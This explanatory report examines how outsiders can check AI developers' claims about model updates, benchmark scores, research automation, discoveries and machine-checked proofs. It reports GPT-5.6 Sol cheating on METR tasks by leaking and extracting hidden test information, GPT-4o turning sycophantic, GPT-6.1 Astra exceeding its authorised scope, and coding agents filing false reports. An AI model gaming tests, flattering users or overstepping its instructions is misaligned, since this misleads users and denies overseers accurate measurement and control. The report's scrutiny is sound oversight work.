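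OpenAI also admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had given too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future. If ChatGPT had returned log probabilities, tracking them would very likely have detected the new weights, but it could not have shown that the model had become sycophantic, which people discovered by talking to it.

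### Why providers don't announce changes

Providers seldom explain why they leave a change unannounced. OpenAI didn't announce a change to GPT-4o because it thought the change was too small to mention. Nebius said it makes changes regularly, which suggests that it sees them as routine maintenance. In a tutorial for customers, the cloud company DigitalOcean similarly describes frequent small changes as essential because the technology usually improves with each one.

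Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can raise its profit by quietly serving a smaller or quantized model, or may send requests to another version when the usual one is overloaded. Providers also have security reasons to limit what they reveal. After researchers showed how to reconstruct a model's full set of probabilities through an API, several providers restricted the features that made this possible. Chauvin accepts that log probabilities could help someone steal a frontier model, so he asks providers to offer them mainly for open-weight and older or weaker models, where theft is less of a concern. He doesn't object to small changes as long as providers disclose them, so that customers can check how the changes affect their own uses.

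Providers who argue that a change is too small to announce have to judge its size in advance, and they can be wrong. OpenAI misjudged the GPT-4o update even though it had far more information than any customer. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose a rule that depends less on this judgement. Providers would log every change to a system prompt, safety classifier, router or similar component within a fixed time, but would repeat their full safety evaluation only if tests showed a large enough shift in the model's abilities or in what it refuses. Such a rule could also clarify laws that impose duties on "substantially" modified models. Someone would still have to set the thresholds, and a provider might tune its model to the tests while its behaviour changed in ways they don't measure.

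### Linking a safety evaluation to the model in use

Unannounced changes also undermine the safety evaluations that developers publish, because readers can't be sure that an evaluation still describes the system in use. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies. It looked for a complete "chain of custody", which requires the evaluation to name the exact version tested, the API to show which version is answering, and the provider to explain which changes lead it to repeat the evaluation or narrow its earlier claims.

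None of the 13 met the full standard. The paper also reports four small experiments on live services, which found that behaviour could vary with the host, the language of the question and the date. One compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3, and another repeated fixed tests for 30 days. Since no provider ties its service to a particular evaluated version, the experiments can't show what caused these differences, or whether the published evaluations allowed for them.

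Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result in a separate review of nine developers. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, so a general lack of testing doesn't explain the gap. But it can be unclear which version of a model those results describe. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't identify which snapshot produced which result. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

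Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but those figures don't describe the released version alone. None of the nine developers, including Anthropic, gave outsiders a way to confirm that the snapshot answering users is the one that was evaluated.

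Developers' terms of service may restrict outsiders who want to check for themselves. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking outright, as Cohere does, or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to cover it. Cohere had the highest percentage score of the nine for disclosure. The researchers want a legal safe harbour for public-interest benchmarking.

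The hosting company Replicate already solves part of the technical problem by identifying each version of a model with a hash, a code calculated from the model's contents that changes when they do. A tester who records the hash can later check that Replicate is offering the same version, as long as Replicate reports it honestly. To avoid relying on the provider's honesty, Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can produce evidence of what they are running. Customers could then verify a model without seeing its weights, but only if the provider chose to install the hardware.

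## How developers' published claims compare with outside checks

Even a customer who could verify exactly which model was running would rely mostly on the developer for information about what it can do. Developers publish benchmark scores, risk assessments and, more recently, figures on how much of their own research AI carries out. Some of these claims can be compared with outside results.

### How much developers publish

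Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public about their flagship models, such as training data, model size and what happens after release. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by some of the index's researchers. The index's own page lists the 2025 average as 41.

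The fall in the average score may overstate how much more secretive companies became in a year. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time, adding some and making several others harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points while publishing the same information as before. They also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without these four, the average would have been between 48 and 50, so they account for about half of the fall.

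Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index, seven scored lower in 2025, while IBM and Writer scored significantly higher. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18, and OpenAI by 14 points. The other four lost fewer than 10 points each, which stricter indicators could easily explain. One cause of Meta's drop is that it published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Mistral's drop is harder to interpret because the company prepared its own report for the index in 2024 but left the researchers to gather the information in 2025.

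Falling cooperation may be the clearest sign of decline. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. Tougher indicators don't directly affect this figure, though the researchers may have contacted different companies each year.

The index also suggests that customers have little information to help them spot an upgrade. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. If a developer never discloses a model's size, its documents won't help a customer who suspects that the model has been replaced with a smaller one. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, possibly because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

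But the index measures how much companies disclose, and a company can disclose a lot and still be wrong about what its model can do. To check the company's claims, someone outside it has to test the model.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two sets of results the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

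Astra reasons privately before each move, and the harnesses differ in what they keep from earlier moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces earlier material with a summary, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had already tried these two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the results in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Under ARC Prize's harness, Sol had to work out the game from scratch at every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, it no longer had access to its oldest moves. Turning on both features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

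ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. The table shows each run's score and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
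| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but this barely affects the comparison, because the adapter score at maximum effort was still 98.6%. Memory made far more difference than effort. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7%, well above its best Standard result. Every adapter run also cost less than every Standard run.

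The 99.9% is more relevant to an operator who uses OpenAI's API with both features switched on, because it comes from a setup like the one OpenAI uses in its own products. An operator whose software discards the model's reasoning between requests may get results closer to the 62.7%. The lower score is also better for comparing suppliers, since ARC Prize gives every model the same Standard interface. However, that interface doesn't show every model at its best. OpenAI trains its models, including Astra, to rely on their earlier reasoning, which the Standard interface discards. Neither score is strong evidence of how well Astra handles messier work, since the games, as ARC Prize points out, have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human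 can.

Comparing scores from different harnesses caused confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which also appeared in the outlet's own launch coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. This is still an eightfold improvement, but well short of a perfect score. A perfect score wouldn't set Astra apart from older models either, since The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

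### Scores that changed after publication

Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that the company had changed five figures, at least some of them within the same day, according to The Next Web. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on the security benchmark ExploitBench went from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Some changes favoured competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark.

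OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. This could explain the hallucination figures, since a couple of points would halve a rate of 4.2%, but it is less convincing for a competitor's score that fell by almost ten points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

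Without such an explanation, readers may not be able to tell whether a developer was correcting a score or looking for a better one. Before the launch, OpenAI sent journalists a draft that gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's adapter result at maximum effort. OpenAI then used the 99.9% result from high effort on its launch page. Both results are real and the difference is small, but a company that can choose among several runs tends to publish the best one. In 2025 critics made a more serious accusation, that Meta had published Llama 4 results from an internal version that differed from the one it released.

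Outsiders also need enough detail to repeat a test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that Astra's system card doesn't even give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark. The testing company Artificial Analysis found a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on its own benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model. OpenAI's 4.2% comes from a different test, so the two results don't contradict each other, but each figure alone would give a customer a very different idea of how far to trust Astra's answers.

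Artificial Analysis was also less impressed with Astra overall. On its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the index the next day, so this ranking applies only to the old version.

### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when an outside organisation runs the tests, the result can depend on its counting method. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and produced three estimates of its 50% time horizon: about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

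A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one preliminary submission, Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade the final submission. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

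METR then had to decide how to count these attempts. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours, and it solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeded 30% of the time, so its horizon is probably shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeded 70% of the time, so its horizon is probably longer. If METR discards the four cheating attempts, the model solved three out of six, which puts its horizon at about 20 hours. METR's real estimates combine tasks of many lengths, but they also differ depending on how METR counts cheating.

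METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

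For an operator who needs work done within the rules, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three estimates. It may still underestimate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The 270-hour figure includes credit for work Sol didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also notes that how instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have brought the estimates closer together.

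METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls Critical for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied and METR had to trust.

OpenAI also had some control over what METR could publish. Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that it didn't change METR's conclusions. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The arrangement did give METR access that ordinary customers don't get,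 including to Sol's unedited reasoning, a version of Sol without the usual safeguards, and reports of misbehaviour inside OpenAI. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents.

### Measuring how much research AI does

Some claims are about things that happen only inside the developer's company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from the companies doing it. This is reasonable, but it means the company making the claim also holds nearly all the evidence for it.

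In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the nonprofit Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and that none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting share as 1% in March.

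Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The forecasting experiments and the false reports from coding agents suggest that models tend to overrate their own success. Rating someone else's project afterward is a different task, so this bias may not apply, but outsiders can't tell without rating a sample of the records.

A rise in the AI-led share of work can also be misread, because the share can grow without people leading any fewer tasks. Suppose that people lead 100 tasks in a month, and that agents later take on another 35 that nobody would have done before. The AI-led share is then 35 out of 135, or 26%, though people still lead 100 tasks. Whether something similar explains Anthropic's figure depends on how the company counts a unit of work.

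A 26% share also doesn't mean that research has become much faster. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably also speeds up the work it collaborates on, so the real gain could be larger. Still, a company could truthfully report a dramatic rise in AI-led work even if its overall progress had not doubled in speed.

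OpenAI warns against a similar mistake in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at API prices.

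These figures measure how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, and an agent that works for eight hours and fails counts as much towards the 3.1 as one that succeeds. OpenAI found that success rates, a more useful measure, generally rose between January and July, but it used an AI classifier to judge the results and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition of the intern, which includes human direction, but makes it seem less independent than the name suggests. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, and that growth in computing power may explain part of the increase in experiments.

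METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the results were weak evidence about the risk because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier finding that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR raised these objections in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, even after allowing for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR criticised the argument for the conclusion, which could still be correct. The review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

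It's hard to say whether the companies' incentives push these figures up or down. High numbers may attract investors, but they also encourage regulation. Anthropic published its index five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and rapid automation would support his case. OpenAI publicly set September 2026 as the target for its research intern, then announced on September 6 that it had met the target by its own measurements.

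Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from other organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees. Anthropic also wants other developers to publish similar figures using a public method, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. The embedded evaluators could test the 26% figure directly if they could rate a random sample of the records Claude rated, without seeing Claude's ratings.

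### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's biologists gave Claude five examples and asked it to search a huge collection of gene sequences for interesting new ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. A similar pattern occurs in CRISPR, the microbial system behind widely used gene-editing tools. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

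A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their work, but they had shared much of it with Claude, including a draft manuscript about the enzymes. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, *The Irish Times*, 2026, reprinted from *The New York Times*).

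Mestre's complaint supports part of Anthropic's claim. If the two groups made "essentially the same finding", as he says, Claude found a real pattern. The claim that the pattern was new is weaker. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed credit only for recognising the repeating pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had noticed the repeats more than a year before. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew about them. On gene editing, nobody has yet shown what the system does, and Anthropic's work has not been peer reviewed.

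To judge Claude's ability, readers need to know whether it could have found the pattern without Mestre's help. Mestre doubts that agents could have found such a rare system so quickly, and he points out that both groups used data from the same 2022 experiment. *The New York Times* reviewed messages and other materials that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research. But these are evidence of what Mestre told Claude in his own conversations, and Claude could have used that information elsewhere only if Anthropic had trained on it or passed it on in some other way. Mestre accepts that "coincidences happen", and two groups searching for the same kind of enzyme could have found the same thing independently.

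There's no good evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, but outsiders can't confirm its denial either. They would need the exact prompts, which Anthropic's report doesn't give, along with the agents' logs and a search of the training data for distinctive passages from Mestre's drafts. Even if that search found nothing, Claude might have picked up hints from another source, such as a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes and lists Mestre as a co-inventor. That filing may have been in Claude's training data.

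### Which claims have held up

Outside checks have often supported developers' narrower claims. ARC Prize itself produced both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, including the 99.9% that OpenAI published. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra the best model the foundation has tested. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also ranked it first on the Standard harness at launch.

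METR judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk improvement in line with the existing trend. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. OpenAI had the same right to review METR's post as it later had for Sol, so this check was not fully independent either.

Scientific claims are easiest to confirm when there is a definite answer to compare them with. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a test in which Claude used raw measurements of a chemical sample to calculate a purity of 96.4%, compared with 96.33% in the laboratory's own report. Anthropic reported this comparison itself, but another chemist with the same files could repeat it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent AI discoveries have been in fields such as mathematics, where checking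 is relatively quick, and that results in the life sciences are harder and more expensive to verify.

On this evidence, developers' claims are most reliable when they give a score for a named model, under stated conditions, on a test that someone else controls. Comparisons with other models are less reliable, because changing the harness or effort level can affect scores more than changing the model. The broadest claims, that AI is speeding up research inside a company or has made a discovery on its own, have the least outside support so far, largely because developers still hold the records needed to check them.

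## How developers decide what to announce, delay or withhold

A developer that holds the only records of what its model can do also chooses which results to publish, when to publish them and whether to release the model. Outsiders then have to work out what it means when the developer says nothing. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually using the example of a seller who knows more than buyers about the quality of the goods.

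### Why silence ought to give a seller away

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that under certain conditions a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet. In their argument, the seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it for free. It can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check its claims.

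Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 50. Every seller above 50 would do better to prove its quality, so a seller at 80 would do so and receive 80. The remaining silent sellers would all be below 50, so buyers would offer them only 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 would then have a reason to disclose, the offer to silent sellers would fall to 12.5, and so on down to 0. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, a developer would gain nothing by staying silent about a safety test, because everyone would assume the worst.

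The unravelling stops partway if sellers must pay to disclose. Suppose that proving quality costs 10, perhaps for an outside audit, and let t be the quality at which a seller is just willing to pay. Everyone below t stays silent, so buyers value silent sellers at t/2. A seller at t earns t − 10 by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when t = 20. Sellers below 20 therefore stay silent and receive 10. A seller with quality 15 would keep only 5 after paying for the proof. More sellers stay silent as the cost rises, and at a cost of 30, everyone below 60 does. An AI developer must also count the loss from whatever rivals or attackers learn from the disclosure, which could be far more than the price of an audit.

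### Why the argument breaks down for AI

Unravelling depends on claims that buyers can check. A score on somebody else's benchmark comes close to being checkable, but a claim that a model can't help anyone attack a power grid doesn't, because a test that finds no such ability may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. Careless developers can make an uncheckable claim as easily as careful developers can, so buyers learn to discount such claims and careful developers gain little by making them.

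Buyers must also know that the seller has something to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers sellers who may have no information. Suppose that only half of developers have tested their models, and that the others can't prove they haven't. Quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosure is free. Out of every 100 developers, 50 are untested and silent, with an average quality of 50. If tested developers below some threshold t also stay silent, there are t/2 of them, with an average quality of t/2. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent developer at the average quality of the combined group. The threshold is where that average equals t, so t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, and tested developers with quality below about 41 stay silent.

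So a developer that knows its model is worth 20 can say nothing, and buyers will still value the model at 41 because they think the developer may not have run the tests. AI developers can often do this because outsiders seldom know which tests a developer has run.

The third difficulty is that developers have several audiences, who want to hear different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses unverifiable claims heard by two audiences at once. Suppose a developer gains 10 if investors believe its model is powerful. If only investors were listening, every developer would claim to have a powerful model, and investors would learn nothing from the claim. Now suppose regulators also hear the claim and respond with restrictions. The restrictions cost a developer with a powerful model 6, because it can spread the expense over large sales, and a developer with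 a weak model 12. Only the first developer still profits from the claim, so both audiences can believe it. But if the restrictions cost the first developer 15, neither developer makes the claim, and the audiences cannot tell which model is powerful.

This makes silence about a dangerous capability especially hard to interpret. If a developer says nothing about its model's hacking ability, the model may be weak at hacking, it may be strong and the developer may fear regulators, or the developer may have no test results.

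### Models held back from the public

The best-known early case is OpenAI's GPT-2. In February 2019, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* described a model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually fluent text, but OpenAI released only a version less than a tenth of that size. It held back the full model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

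Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and the outcome doesn't show whether they were right. The danger may never have been serious, or the nine-month delay may have given people time to prepare. OpenAI couldn't have kept the ability to itself for long. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves.

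In April 2026, after a leak had revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced the model but did not offer it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies and maintainers of important software access so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Two months later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, which suggests that it saw the earlier restriction as a way to gain time to build them.

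OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before releasing it. On August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the most severe level in its safety framework, for cybersecurity (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

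In Grossman's and Dye's models, sellers either prove what they know or say nothing, so they could not have made OpenAI's August statement that it did not know. That statement was useful to outsiders, who could otherwise have taken OpenAI's silence to mean that the tests had found no problem.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision became public on September 28 through a report in *The Wall Street Journal* (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). An agent that exceeds its instructions would worry customers and regulators, so a developer has a strong reason to keep such a result quiet. Customers never received the model, so they can't test how serious the failures were.

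### Mathematics from a model nobody else can use

A developer can also keep a model private and publish what it produces. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in mathematics. It didn't say which problems or when it would publish the solutions, and some mathematicians complained that they had nothing to check, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had started training the model only on August 28, according to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026), a news agency report of September 23.

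OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members are unpaid and have no say in any company's decisions. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Since companies were running such tests anyway, it also listed what they should publish with their results.

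On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it had drawn on the group's recommendations, and it did follow some of them.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| The model's name | Only that it is an internal frontier model |
| The prompts | None |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
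| The time taken and cost of each result | Estimates of computation, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Statistics on attempts, with roughly 4,000 problems posed |
| Computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Code for some of the papers, with more to follow |

The figure of 4,000 problems is useful because a list of successes alone could come from a model that nearly always fails. But it isn't enough to calculate a success rate. OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family corresponds to one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, and if each manuscript does, about 18%. However, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that a family can contain alternative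 proofs or consequences of one result. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved other problems too.

Without the prompts, readers also can't tell how much help the model had. A model that solves a problem from a bare statement has shown more ability than one that was told which method to try. OpenAI says that most results came from one fixed procedure, which limits how much help its staff could have given on each. But two of the most striking results, one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and one proving a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not use that procedure.

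The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this* also reports AGMAI's concern about a two-tier system, in which companies with private models get ahead of everyone else in the field. OpenAI replies that it needs to evaluate its internal models on science to build better tools for scientists. It says it is working to release this model responsibly, but it gave no date.

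### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests each step against basic rules of logic. Such a proof comes closer than anything else AI developers publish to the claims in Grossman's and Milgrom's theory, because an outsider can check it without trusting the company. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains why the check still takes some care.

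The reader first has to check that the code states the right theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post's two lines of Lean appear to state this, but they cover all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though no valid proof of it could exist. A statement that is accidentally much easier than the real theorem would be harder to notice, because it could have a valid proof.

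About 45% of OpenAI's papers had some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, though readers might easily assume it did. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

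Someone must then run the code, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The checker can also be wrong. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean to get a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem marked as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that mathematicians guard against such bugs by running several checkers written in different programming languages, which are unlikely to all have the same bug.

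### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These precautions mattered on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. It states that every zero other than the negative even integers has real part 1/2. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

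Early reports called the claim unverified, but within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, the Lean mathematical library they maintain, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted every step. Two of those checkers have formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

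By December the proof had passed every check a computer could make, but the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said its rules predate AI and it had not decided what to do. Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version of the hypothesis, but the communities' statement does not certify that proof.

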